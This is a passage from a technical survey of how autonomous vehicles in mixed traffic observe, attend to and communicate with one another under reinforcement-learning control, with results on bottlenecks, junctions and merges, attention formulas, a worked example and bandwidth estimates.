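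Every set also includes the vehicle's own speed, position and standstill timer. The minimal set isn't local, because it includes the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, which no vehicle can count for itself. Only the radar set, used alone, is local.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each controller with 2,400 vehicles arriving per hour. Simulated human drivers filled the road for 300 seconds, and the learned policy then drove the autonomous vehicles for 1,000 seconds, choosing a new acceleration every 2.5 seconds. The policy controlled them only on the stretch just before the bottleneck, and elsewhere they followed the simulator's ordinary driving rule. For each combination of observations and penetration rate, the researchers trained with 35 random seeds and kept the best controller. They measured outflow over the last 500 seconds of a test run. With 3,500 vehicles arriving per hour, the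 outflows were as follows.

| Penetration rate | Minimal | Minimal + aggregate | Radar + aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 ± 83 | 1,813 ± 114 | 1,817 ± 80 |
| 10% | 1,829 ± 46 | 1,863 ± 76 | 1,888 ± 47 |
| 20% | 1,811 ± 29 | 1,897 ± 46 | 1,980 ± 48 |
| 40% | 1,878 ± 40 | 1,910 ± 46 | 2,034 ± 45 |

The uncontrolled road carries about 1,550 vehicles an hour. At 40% penetration, the minimal set raises throughput by 21%, and the radar and aggregate sets together raise it by 31%, the same gain the researchers obtained with a traffic light at the entrance. At 5% penetration, the choice of observations makes no measurable difference.

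This is probably because a few autonomous vehicles can make little use of good information. When 5% of vehicles are autonomous, each leads 19 human drivers on average, who all follow when it moves off, so it can only choose when to release a block of twenty. At 40%, each leads one or two, so the autonomous vehicles can regulate the flow finely if they can determine which should go next.

The gain at 40% penetration comes mostly from a wider view of the surroundings. Adding average road speeds to the minimal set brings 32 more vehicles an hour, and replacing the single vehicle ahead with the nearest vehicles in every lane brings another 124. At 20%, the two changes add about the same, 86 and 83. The minimal set also includes the hand-designed controller's suggested waiting time, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate these changes. Each entry describes only the best of 35 controllers,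 so a difference of 30 vehicles may be due to luck in training. Training at 40% was unstable, and Vinitsky and colleagues could not tell whether those controllers were close to the best possible.

All three columns include the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, so the table does not show the effect of limiting a vehicle to its own sensors. A separate controller was trained on the radar set alone, but only at 10% penetration. Its throughput was about 100 vehicles an hour lower than with radar plus aggregate. If the gap is the same at 3,500 arrivals, radar alone gives roughly 1,790 vehicles an hour, which is about 240 of the 340 gained with radar plus aggregate. That is close to the 1,829 of the minimal set, so on this road the count seems to improve throughput about as much as a view of the other lanes. At 40% penetration, dropping the count could reduce throughput by more or less than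 this.

The simulated radar was also better than a real one, since it had unlimited range and could detect vehicles hidden behind others. Capping its range did little harm to controllers trained on a mixture of penetration rates, but those controllers still had the road-level data.

*Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (Papala, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) objects that this work is not fully decentralised, because even the minimal set needs the count and all vehicles share one global reward. The objection is right about the count, but the shared reward matters less, since a simulator can supply it during training and the finished controller doesn't need it.

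### How radar alone could be enough

Vinitsky and colleagues offer three explanations for the success of radar alone, and they tested none of them separately:

- The vehicles may have learned a scheme that does not depend on how many vehicles are in the bottleneck.
- They may infer the number from what they can see. A stopped vehicle inside the bottleneck suggests a jam, and a fast one suggests free flow.
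- They may signal by motion, choosing speeds and gaps from which others can read the number. For example, a speed between 2 and 3 metres per second could mean up to five vehicles in the bottleneck, and a speed between 3 and 4 could mean six to ten.

At 10% penetration, each autonomous vehicle brings nine others with it, so an outflow of 1,800 vehicles an hour needs one release every 20 seconds. Autonomous vehicles could come close to that rate without using the count, by waiting a fixed time on their standstill timers. This would suit a simulation with steady arrivals, but it would not clear a jam once one had formed.

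*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) distinguishes explicit communication, which uses a dedicated channel, from implicit signals, which teammates get by observing an agent's physical position as part of their ordinary observations. An implicit signal need not be deliberate. People often use such signals on the road, and *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a driver slowing slightly, which shows that they are about to yield.

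There is strong reason to doubt that signalling contributed much on the Bay Bridge road. The learned policy acts only before the bottleneck, so an autonomous vehicle inside it drives by the same rule as the simulated humans and cannot use its speed as a signal. Vehicles on the approach could signal to those beside or behind them, but only after some vehicle had inferred the count from the traffic ahead. Inference is therefore the more probable explanation.

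In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), each simulated car could send one bit to the car behind. The paper measured signalling by the mutual information between the bit and the sender's next action, meaning how much the bit revealed about that action. Cars at a junction relied on the bit more when their view of the road was less reliable.

A researcher could use the same measure to estimate how much a vehicle's approach speed reveals about the number of vehicles in the bottleneck. To show that the vehicles are signalling, the researcher would also need evidence that others treat the speed as a message, because any driver slows for a queue and so reveals that there is one. The radar observations mark which neighbours are autonomous, so the researcher could switch that mark to "human" and see whether the following vehicles behave differently. Vinitsky and colleagues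 describe their own evidence of coordination as circumstantial.

### Junctions

At a junction without traffic lights, a vehicle mainly needs to know about nearby vehicles approaching on the other roads. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, designed a compact observation for this case. They split each approach lane into chains, each made up of one autonomous vehicle and the human drivers behind it. An autonomous vehicle observes the speed and distance to the junction of the first and last vehicles in its own chain. In each of the other lanes, it observes the first and last vehicles of the next chain, and the last of any human drivers ahead of that chain who have no autonomous vehicle leading them.

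At a four-way junction with one lane on each approach, this summary covers eleven vehicles with 22 numbers, however long the queues are. It leaves out little that matters, because the human drivers in the middle of a chain can only follow the vehicle in front.

Yan and Wu's reward increased with each vehicle that left the network and fell by five for each collision. They compared throughput with that of traffic lights that lost no time to amber and whose timings they had optimised separately for each of 16 combinations of traffic flow. On two linked junctions of one-way roads, the vehicles nearly matched the lights' throughput when 33% to 50% of traffic was controlled. Without instruction, they let groups from each road through in turn, with larger groups from the busier road.

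Throughput was lower at penetration rates of 10% and 15%, when the network might contain only three autonomous vehicles at a time. It was also lower at 100%, which Yan and Wu attribute to the difficulty of training about 30 vehicles to act together. Part of this loss may come from the controlled vehicles' lower acceleration limit, which was 1.5 metres per second squared, compared with 2.6 for the simulated human drivers. At a four-way junction, 50% penetration clearly did better than 33%.

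Local observation also let the controller work on a larger network. Yan and Wu trained the policy on two junctions, then ran it on a grid of nine without further training. It still beat their baseline methods, although the results were more modest than on the small network. A controller whose input had a fixed slot for every vehicle in the small network could not have run on a larger one.

This problem is easier than those at real junctions because all traffic went straight on and the autonomous vehicles were evenly spaced. A single car also probably could not sense the tail of a queue on a side road, since buildings and other vehicles would often hide it, so in practice this observation might require roadside cameras or radio.

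Later work moved to more realistic junctions. *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) uses complex layouts and real traffic demand, and simulates the errors that arise when observations are sent by radio. With 60% to 70% of vehicles controlled, its method gave shorter average waits than traffic lights, including at five junctions not used in training. Yan and Wu needed a smaller share of controlled vehicles, but their task was easier and they measured throughput rather than waiting time. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines signals at some junctions in a network with vehicles acting on local conditions at the rest.

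### How many neighbours, and which features

*Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention* (Ta, Le and colleagues, 2025) varies what each autonomous vehicle observes. It simulates vehicles joining a two-lane motorway from a ramp while a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, approaches at twice the speed of the human drivers. Each autonomous vehicle receives a table with one row per nearby vehicle, including itself. The six columns give each vehicle's relative position and speed along and across the road, whether the row is occupied, and whether it describes the priority vehicle.

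The table first passes through a self-attention layer, which works in three steps:

1. The layer computes three vectors from each row, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares each row's query with every row's key and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It replaces each row with the weighted average of all the values.

The attention layer outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. The row for a slow car ahead can then take account of a fast car approaching from behind. All the rows come from one vehicle's own observation, so the layer passes no information between vehicles.

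Ta and colleagues compared this controller with three standard ones over three random seeds. In light traffic it did about as well as the others. In their two hardest settings, with eight and twelve ordinary vehicles, it kept improving while the others failed to learn a workable policy.

Ta and colleagues then changed the number of rows. With two, four or six rows, a vehicle observes at most one, three or five others. Fewer rows gave better results in light traffic, and more rows did in dense traffic. One plausible reason is that in light traffic the extra rows are often empty or describe vehicles that don't affect the decision, while in dense traffic more vehicles might brake or cut in. They suggest letting the number of rows vary with the traffic.

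Ta and colleagues also removed or added columns in the table. In light and medium traffic, the vehicles learned well even with some information missing. In dense traffic, removing the other vehicles' speeds made learning much worse, and adding the angles at which vehicles pointed also hurt. Removing relative positions made no difference, perhaps because the table lists only the closest vehicles, so a vehicle's presence in it already shows that it is near. The experiments measured reward, which heavily penalises crashes and stalling, so they do not show how much each column affects throughput.

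Speed information is not always necessary. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2023) trained one autonomous vehicle to smooth out stop-and-go waves among 21 human drivers on a circular road. The vehicle did as well when it observed only the distance to the car in front as when it observed both distances and speeds. On a single-lane ring, the vehicle has to keep a steady gap and can correct a mistake later. A merging vehicle needs to know how fast others are moving because it has to predict where they will be a few seconds ahead.

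Designers can also choose neighbours by role rather than distance. In *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (Bin Mohaya and Seiler, 2026), a vehicle near a motorway merge observes only the vehicle directly ahead and the one approaching on the other road. A rule that took the nearest vehicles might instead select cars behind it, which matter less to the decision. The vehicle records the position, speed and acceleration of both neighbours over the last ten steps, about one second. With four numbers about itself, that makes 84 inputs.

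The word "attention" in their title refers both to the choice of the two vehicles, which the researchers fixed by hand, and to the weighting of moments in the past second, which the network learned. When they removed the learned weighting, training broke down within 300 episodes. The full controller had fewer collisions and higher speeds than the simulator's standard model of human driving, but used slightly more fuel.

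Bin Mohaya and Seiler did not train a version that observes more than two vehicles, so their result shows that two can be enough for a good controller but not that two are best. Their traffic was also light, with sixteen vehicles setting off over 100 seconds, or under 600 an hour across three lanes. All were autonomous, and none could change lane. Under such conditions, the findings of Ta and colleagues would also favour observing only a few vehicles.

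### A car that observes only the one in front

Papala and colleagues go further and give each car only the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. They use the Nagel–Schreckenberg model, which divides a closed loop of road into cells and moves cars in steps. At each step a car speeds up by one unit if it can, slows down if it would hit the next car, brakes by one more unit with probability p, and then moves. The random braking is enough to produce jams that travel backwards along the road.

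Some of the cars replace this behaviour with a drive to maximise empowerment, which is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will observe later. For a horizon of n steps,

Eₙ(s) = max I(Sₜ₊ₙ ; Aₜⁿ | s),

where Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state that follows it, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If outcomes are certain, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the car can reach. A car moving at speed 2 on an open road can choose any speed from 0 to 3, so with a one-step horizon it can reach four states and has an empowerment of 2 bits. Directly behind a stopped car it can reach only one state and has none. A car that seeks high empowerment therefore tends to leave room in front of itself and to avoid getting trapped behind slow vehicles.

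Papala and colleagues use data only to estimate a table of how likely an ordinary car at one speed is to move at any other speed in the next step. Their controller learns neither a policy nor a reward, and the cars compute everything else from the rules of the model. Each traffic density has its own table, so a car relies on information about the whole road even though it senses only the car ahead. On a real road, it would need some way to estimate the density, or one table that works across a range of densities.

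Flow improved by up to about 27% when p was 0.2 and 58% when it was 0.5, and the average time cars spent stationary in jams fell by up to 85%. Flow dropped slightly in light traffic, and the method stopped helping in very dense traffic, though a longer horizon let it help at higher densities. Much of the benefit comes from how the cars start moving. Ordinary cars in this model sometimes brake at random even when stationary, which prolongs jams. The empowered cars do not, and they need no distant information to avoid this hesitation.

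Papala and colleagues compared their cars only with ordinary traffic, so it is unclear how much a car that simply skipped the random braking would achieve. Their road also has no bottleneck, where some vehicles have to hold back and the number already inside matters.

### When a wider view helps and when it adds noise

Letting a vehicle observe more cannot lower the best achievable reward, but it can make training harder. Whether a trained controller benefits depends on whether the added inputs contain information that changes the vehicle's best action, and on how hard that information is to pick out.

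Villarreal and colleagues compared local images with hand-designed numerical observations on several roads. The images show the traffic around each autonomous vehicle from above, but not its speed. One test used the Bay Bridge layout with lorries, buses and motorcycles among the cars, and 10% of the vehicles were autonomous. The numerical observations included average positions and speeds on stretches of road and the outflow over the last 20 seconds.

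| Vehicles arriving per hour | Human drivers only | Local images | Road-level numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1,449 ± 23 | 1,498 ± 27 | 1,529 ± 49 |
| 2,500 | 1,447 ± 14 | 1,507 ± 29 | 1,513 ± 25 |

The road-level numbers led by 31 and 6 vehicles an hour, which is within the spread of the results. Both controllers improved on human drivers by at most 6%, much less than those of Vinitsky and colleagues. The comparison is therefore a weak test of what road-level data are worth, because a controller that gains little from any observation can't lose much when some of it is missing. The controller that used images also received them from up to 15 vehicles at once, so it had a view of many places along the road, and the comparison isn't strictly between local and global information.

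At an unsignalled crossing, numerical road-level data gave a clearer advantage. Average speed was 5.9 metres per second with this data, 4.75 with an image of the 50-by-50-metre area around the junction, and 3.5 with human drivers alone. Villarreal and colleagues think the numerical data helped by showing exactly which cars were standing still on the side roads.

At a motorway merge, controllers given images achieved average speeds 3% to 8% higher than those given numerical observations at three of five traffic levels. The images may have helped because they contained more of the information that mattered to a merging vehicle. The numerical observation lists only each autonomous vehicle's speed and the speeds and distances of the vehicles directly ahead of and behind it. This leaves out most cars on the ramp, some of which can appear in an image covering about 41 metres. The researchers instead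 present the result as evidence that local information is better than global information.

Clearer cases in which a wider view does harm come from games. In *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Wu and Wu (2025) trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II with different limits on how far each unit could see. In one battle with a mixture of unit types, teams won 69% of the time with a sight range of 9, 57% with a range of 15 and 19% with a range of 21. In another, the same change lowered the win rate only from 85% to 78%. The loss must come from training. They also cite an earlier study of a simulated traffic junction, in which agents with a limited range did better than those with a very short range and those that could see everything.

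The best observation range can also change during training. In a game where players cooperate to collect food, a range of 2 cells gave the best results early on but then stopped improving, and ranges of 4 and 6 overtook it. In a simulated warehouse, a range of 1 worked well throughout.

Liao and colleagues turned this into a method that chooses the range during training. At the start of each episode it gives every candidate range d the score

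average return with d + 2 √(log min(e, 5000) / N(d)),

where e is the number of the episode, N(d) is how often the method has used d in the last 5,000 episodes, and the average covers the same episodes. It then trains for one episode with the highest-scoring range. The second term is large for ranges it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them. In the mixed battle, with ranges up to 21 available, the win rate rose from 19% to 71%. The method did not win everywhere, and in a few settings it scored slightly below a fixed range. In the food game it usually started with short ranges and moved to longer ones. A fixed schedule from short to long also beat training at the full range, but performance dropped at each switch.

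As with the simulated chain of machines, the harm may come from a network used only in training. The network that evaluated the team in these experiments took all the agents' observations as input, so a longer range also made that input larger. Choosing a range within a single training run would also save time on a road like the Bay Bridge, where Vinitsky and colleagues needed 24 hours to train a controller.

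## Giving every vehicle the full state through attention

A full-state controller has to take in every vehicle on the road, and the number of vehicles keeps changing. Earlier central controllers handled this with a fixed-length list. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) divided a junction into lane segments and gave each segment enough slots in the list for the vehicles it would hold in a jam. Vehicles were assigned to slots in order of their distance from the stop line, and default values filled the empty slots.

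Fixed-length lists of vehicles cause two problems in training. Wright and Horowitz (2019), in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard central controller for a merge of two single-lane roads, which can command at most N vehicles. When fewer are present, the simulator discards the surplus commands, and when more are present, some drive uncontrolled. The network isn't told which commands had no effect, so it may wrongly attribute rewards to them. An ordinary network also has to learn the same lesson separately for each position in the list, because every car in a queue moves up one position when the first car leaves.

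### How attention combines vehicles

An attention network treats the vehicles as a set and represents each one as a token, a vector that a small network computes from the vehicle's features. Ta and colleagues applied attention to a single vehicle's table of its neighbours, but the same calculation can run on tokens for every vehicle on the road.

Three matrices, learned in training and shared by all vehicles, turn each token hᵢ into its query qᵢ, key kᵢ and value vᵢ. For vehicle i, with a mask mᵢⱼ added, the weights and the output are

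αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d + mᵢₗ)

outᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with that length. The mask mᵢⱼ is 0 if vehicle i may use information from vehicle j. Otherwise it is −∞, which makes the weight exactly zero. The network then adds outᵢ to vehicle i's own vector, so the vehicle keeps its own features along with the information it gets through attention. Most designs run several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and Wright and Horowitz use four.

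Since the output is a sum, the order of the vehicles makes no difference and the same weights work for any number of them. The query also identifies the vehicle being controlled, so two vehicles waiting at the entrance to a bottleneck can share one network and one full-state input and still behave differently.

### One network in a local and a full-state version

Yan and colleagues built their 2024 controllers as a pair on this mechanism. Each vehicle enters the network as eight numbers.

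| Feature | Numbers | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the map | 2 | as a share of the map's dimensions |
| Heading | 2 | sine and cosine of the angle |
| Speed | 1 | as a share of the speed limit |
| Turn signal | 1 | −1 for right, 0 for none, 1 for left |
| Category | 1 | −1 for human-driven, 0 for autonomous but inactive, 1 for autonomous and active |
| Travel time | 1 | seconds since entering the map, divided by 300, or −1 for human-driven vehicles |

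An autonomous vehicle is active, meaning it follows the learned policy, only on certain stretches near the bottleneck. Elsewhere it drives by the simulator's ordinary rules. The features don't include a vehicle's destination, so other vehicles can infer it only from the turn signal.

The policy network first turns each row of eight numbers into a token. It takes the tokens of the active vehicles as queries and the tokens of all vehicles as keys and values. Two attention layers follow, each with a small feed-forward network that processes every vehicle's vector separately. A final linear step scores each active vehicle's six possible actions.

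In the local version, the mask hides every vehicle beyond the sensing range, which is 100 metres in one set of experiments and 50 in another. Both layers use the same keys and values. Only the query changes, so in the second layer a vehicle attends to the same neighbours again, using what it gathered in the first. Yan and colleagues describe the policy as fully decentralised because no vehicle uses anything that another has computed.

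Radar and a camera can measure a neighbour's position, heading, speed and turn signal, but not how long it has been on the road. Yan and colleagues include this time as a feature and set it to −1 for human-driven vehicles, assuming that only autonomous ones can record and communicate it. The local version therefore seems to need a short radio broadcast from nearby autonomous vehicles, unless the designer drops this feature.

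The full-state version removes the mask, so every active vehicle can attend to every vehicle on the map. It also updates the active vehicles' vectors between layers and uses them as keys and values in the second layer, while human-driven vehicles keep their original tokens. Each active vehicle can therefore use what the first layer computed for the others, and Yan and colleagues say this lets the vehicles "communicate implicitly with each other in the policy".

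The two versions differ by both changes at once, so researchers cannot tell which one caused a difference in performance. This matters because the full-state version often did no better than the local one. A researcher could separate the causes by training a controller that has the full state but keeps its keys and values fixed. Another comparison would keep the mask and update the vectors. Information could then travel up to 100 metres per layer, so a vehicle could learn something about traffic 200 metres away through a neighbour in between.

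### A worked example with three vehicles

Suppose autonomous vehicle A follows 50 metres behind autonomous vehicle B in a single lane. A human-driven car, C, has stopped 80 metres ahead of B. Both autonomous vehicles have a sensing range of 100 metres, so B observes C but A does not. B has not yet begun to brake, so A cannot detect the hazard from B's own features.

To keep the arithmetic short, let each token carry one number for danger, 1 for the stopped car and 0 for A and B, and use it as the value. Suppose A's query is (2, 4, 0, 0) and B's key is (0, 1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. The other scores below are also invented, chosen so that each vehicle gives most weight to the one directly ahead. The scores are the same in both layers, and the example omits the feed-forward step.

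| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A's query | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A's weights with C masked | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| A's weights with no mask | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Scores for B's query | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B's weights | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

In the local version, A attends only to itself and B, which both carry 0, so its number stays at 0 through both layers. If the mask is removed but the keys and values stay fixed, C adds 0.090 to A's number in each layer, bringing it to 0.180.

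In the full-state version, A also has 0.090 after the first layer, but B now has 0.665 because it gave most of its weight to C. In the second layer, A draws on B's new vector and gains

0.245 × 0.090 + 0.665 × 0.665 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.554,

which brings it to 0.644. Suppose finally that A slows down with probability 1/(1 + e^(1 − 4x)), where x is its number.

| Version | A's number after two layers | Probability that A slows down |
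|---|---|---|
| Local | 0 | 27% |
| No mask, fixed keys and values | 0.180 | 43% |
| No mask, updated vectors | 0.644 | 83% |

If C had been moving, A's number would be 0 in all three versions and A would slow down 27% of the time. A's action therefore depends on what lies ahead of B, even though nobody designed a message to carry that information. About 70% of A's final number came through B's updated vector.

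Updating the vectors gives A no new information, because A can already observe C once the mask is lifted. Training could in principle teach A to give C more weight directly. The update makes this unnecessary, since the first layer has already processed B's situation and the second can use the result. The best achievable reward stays the same, but a small two-layer network may learn a good policy more easily this way.

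The example also shows that attention weights can mislead. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using them as a sign of which vehicles a controller takes into account. In the second layer, A gives B a weight of 0.665 and C only 0.090, yet the danger A responds to comes entirely from C.

### Each vehicle's action is still a separate draw

The network outputs separate probabilities over the six actions for each active vehicle. A mask removes impossible actions, such as moving right from the rightmost lane. The controller then samples each vehicle's action separately, so the joint policy is still a product of individual policies, as under local control, but each one now depends on the full state s.

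Wright and Horowitz prove that their attention policy has this product form. They use this result to train the policy with a standard single-agent algorithm, since the product is an ordinary probability for any number of vehicles.

Sampling each vehicle's action separately does not lower the expected reward once the policy is deterministic. In the earlier example, the two vehicles at the entrance to the bottleneck go with probabilities x and y and have an expected reward of 2x + 2y − 3xy. Both probabilities depend on the same state, so training can move x towards 1 and y towards 0, and the expected reward then approaches 2. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, it is 1.73.

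But early in training, the policy has to try different actions. With both probabilities at one half, the expected reward is only 1.25. A controller that drew a joint action could toss a single coin to decide which vehicle goes, testing both orders equally often and earning 2 every time. On the road that narrows from four lanes to one, as many as 16 vehicles can be active at once, which gives 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹², joint actions. Yan and colleagues suspect that this is why their controllers sometimes did worse when most vehicles were autonomous.

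Other designs do draw joint actions. In 2021 Yan and colleagues had one controller choose every second from four options at a three-way junction, each of which stops the autonomous vehicles on a particular set of routes. A single draw then commits all of them, but the vehicles cannot do anything that is not on the menu. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes the Multi-Agent Transformer, which keeps all the individual actions and produces them in sequence. Each agent's action depends on those already chosen:

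π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This form can represent any joint distribution. At the bottleneck, the first vehicle could go or wait at random, and the second would do the opposite. However, it requires one step of computation per vehicle instead of a single step for all of them.

### What the full-state version needs on the road

In the simulator, one program holds all the tokens, so lifting the mask takes almost no extra work. On a real road, one or more computers have to collect the data and run the network. The simplest arrangement is a roadside computer that receives every vehicle's features and sends back actions. The vehicles could instead run the network together, each computing its own vector and broadcasting it before every layer. Or each vehicle could broadcast only its features and run the whole network itself, including the computations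 for the other vehicles.

The radio traffic for 16 active vehicles is easy to estimate. Assume one decision a second, as in the controllers of Yan and colleagues, 32 bits per number, and vectors of 256 numbers, the width that Yu and colleagues use in a similar network. Assume also that one broadcast reaches everybody, and ignore packet headers and lost messages. Sharing vectors before both layers then takes

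16 vehicles × 2 layers × 256 numbers × 32 bits = 262,144 bits per decision.

| Arrangement | What each active vehicle sends | Total per second |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside computer | 8 features, and it receives one action | about 4 kilobits |
| Vehicles share their vectors | 256 numbers before each of two layers | about 262 kilobits |
| Every vehicle runs the whole network | 8 features | about 4 kilobits |

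Sharing vectors would take about 3.9 megabits a second if each vehicle had to send its vector separately to the 15 others. Every vehicle can compute the initial tokens itself, so sending the eight features before the first layer and a vector only before the second would roughly halve the 262 kilobits.

When vehicles share their vectors, delay is a tighter limit than data volume, because no vehicle can start the second layer until all the vectors from the first have arrived. Yu and colleagues measured a one-way delay of 8.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. If 16 vehicles took turns sending, each with that delay, one round would take 136 milliseconds and two rounds would take 272. Even by this estimate, which is probably pessimistic, two rounds would fit within a one-second decision interval, but they would take too long for a controller that acts ten times a second.

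A roadside computer avoids these rounds because it runs all the layers itself. In the system of Yu and colleagues, turning sensor data into a description of the scene takes about 29 milliseconds, transmission takes 8.5, and running the network takes 42. The vehicle then takes 100 milliseconds to respond, more than half of the total of roughly 180. But the computer takes control only within 25 metres of the junction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second crosses that area in a little over three seconds, long enough for three or four decisions at the rate used by Yan and colleagues. Metering traffic into a bottleneck would require coverage over a much longer stretch of road.

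Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, leave more of the driving to the vehicles. Each connected vehicle sends its current state and a coarse outline of its route to a server near the junction. The server replies with at most two points on that route, one at the entry to the junction and one at the exit, with a time window for crossing each. The vehicle plans its own motion and checks that it can keep to the windows safely, so it still has a plan if the connection is lost.

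Coordination needs the least equipment when every vehicle runs the whole network. Wright and Horowitz point out that with their design each vehicle can compute its own action from whatever states it has. Their policy has only one attention layer, so vehicles have no updated vectors to exchange. *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several layers. Each robot in a team sends its position and one vector, then runs all the layers on its own copy of everyone's data and keeps only its own result.

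In one simulation, 100 robots had to reach 100 goals in an area one kilometre square. Each robot received data directly from only its three nearest neighbours and relayed it onwards. The robots reached about 85% of the goals. They moved freely and learned by imitating a central planner, so the result supports the computing method but does not show that it would be useful in traffic.

A vehicle can recompute the other vehicles' vectors exactly only if they all have the same data. Suppose A's information about C is a second old and shows C still moving, while B has already observed C stop. A then computes a vector for B that gives no sign of braking and carries on, although B is about to brake. If the vehicles had exchanged their updated vectors, A would have received B's newer information. Recomputing and exchanging vectors give identical actions under perfect communication but can fail differently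 when messages arrive late.

The estimates so far leave out the human-driven vehicles, whose features the full-state version also needs. Each one adds 256 bits, so 40 of them would add only about 10 kilobits, but something has to observe them. If a single lane has 20 metres of road per vehicle, a 5% penetration rate puts autonomous vehicles 400 metres apart on average. If each senses 100 metres in both directions, at least half the lane goes unobserved. A controller that relies on the full state therefore needs roadside sensors at low penetration rates, even if no roadside computer makes the decisions.

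### From merging policies to roadside computers and language models

Attention was introduced to these controllers to better process information that a central controller already had. Wright and Horowitz compared their attention policy with an ordinary network that received the vehicles' observations in one padded list. The attention policy earned more reward with at most five controlled vehicles and with up to 17. This suggests that the improvement came from the architecture rather than from extra information, so a full-state controller that does badly may have the wrong kind of network.

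They also tested how finely the attention layer needs to distinguish between vehicles. In one version, it distinguished the vehicle itself, the two controlled vehicles ahead, the two behind, and everything farther off in either direction. In another, it treated all vehicles alike. All versions reached about the same final reward, but those with more categories learned faster and more consistently.

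Later networks have more layers, and many run beside the road. Klimke and colleagues connect only vehicles whose paths may conflict or that follow one another. A human driver's turn is unknown until they enter the junction, so the graph links that car to every vehicle it might obstruct and drops the unnecessary links once it enters. This masks vehicles by relevance, whereas the local version by Yan and colleagues masks them by distance. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025), a roadside unit with a laser scanner runs separate policies for different roles, joined by self-attention so that the number of vehicles can vary.

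Yu and colleagues use three layers, each of which updates every controlled vehicle's vector. During training they vary the number of vehicles at random and mask the empty places. The full system finished learning in about 250 episodes, compared with around 500 without self-attention and more than 800 without an initial stage of learning from recorded traffic.

Some recent designs do without attention between vehicles. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026), a central network observes the positions and speeds of all vehicles and broadcasts the same four numbers to each of them. Every vehicle combines these with its own position and speed, then chooses once a second whether to accelerate or brake. At 32 bits per number, the broadcast takes 128 bits regardless of the number of vehicles.

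After training with three controlled vehicles, the system completed 94% of runs with five. But the central network's input has only five places, which brings back the fixed list that attention had made unnecessary. The vehicles also cannot observe one another directly, and one that misses the broadcast has no information about the rest of the traffic.

At the opposite extreme, vehicles can share the internal state of very large networks. *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) uses driving models that are built on language models and turn camera images into driving decisions. One car sends another some of the keys and values its model has computed, and the receiving car adds them to its own. Each exchange carries between about 100 kilobytes and 4.9 megabytes, compared with one kilobyte for a vector of 256 numbers.

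In simulations with two cars, sharing the keys and values of every layer could make a car brake for a hazard that only the other car faced. Chen and colleagues call this agent identity confusion. They trace it to the later layers, where the description of the scene has already merged with the sender's plans. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other faults. With one of the models, the first car's score was as follows.

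| Layers shared | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7 |
| First 10% | 35.5 |
| First 30% | 35.7 |
| First 50% | 34.7 |
| All | 32.5 |

Sharing every layer was still better than sharing nothing, but it lost about a third of the gain. These models never trained together, so they could not learn how to treat another car's vectors. The full-state controller of Yan and colleagues may not have this problem, because one set of weights learns both to produce the vectors and to use them. If it does, the problem could make a controller with more information drive worse, and a version with the full state but fixed keys and values would avoid it.

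## Sending learned messages between vehicles

Researchers can train the sender and the receiver as one system, whereas Chen and colleagues connected models that had been trained separately. Each vehicle senses only its own surroundings, and a network condenses this data into a vector that the vehicle sends by radio. The meaning of the numbers in the vector is learned in training, along with the driving. Vehicles can then get information about traffic beyond the range of their own sensors without roadside cameras. The best reward such a controller could achieve, J_msg, lies between J_local and J_full.

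### How a network learns what to send

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced an early design of this kind, called CommNet. Every agent runs a copy of the same network. An encoder turns agent j's observation into a vector hⱼ, the agent broadcasts it, and each receiver averages what arrives:

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) × Σₗ hₗ, with the sum over every agent l other than j.

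Here J is the number of agents. A small network then computes agent j's new vector from hⱼ and cⱼ. The agents can repeat the exchange several times before a decoder turns each agent's last vector into action probabilities. The formula divides by the number of senders, so it works for teams of any size. A version for moving vehicles averages only over vehicles within radio range.

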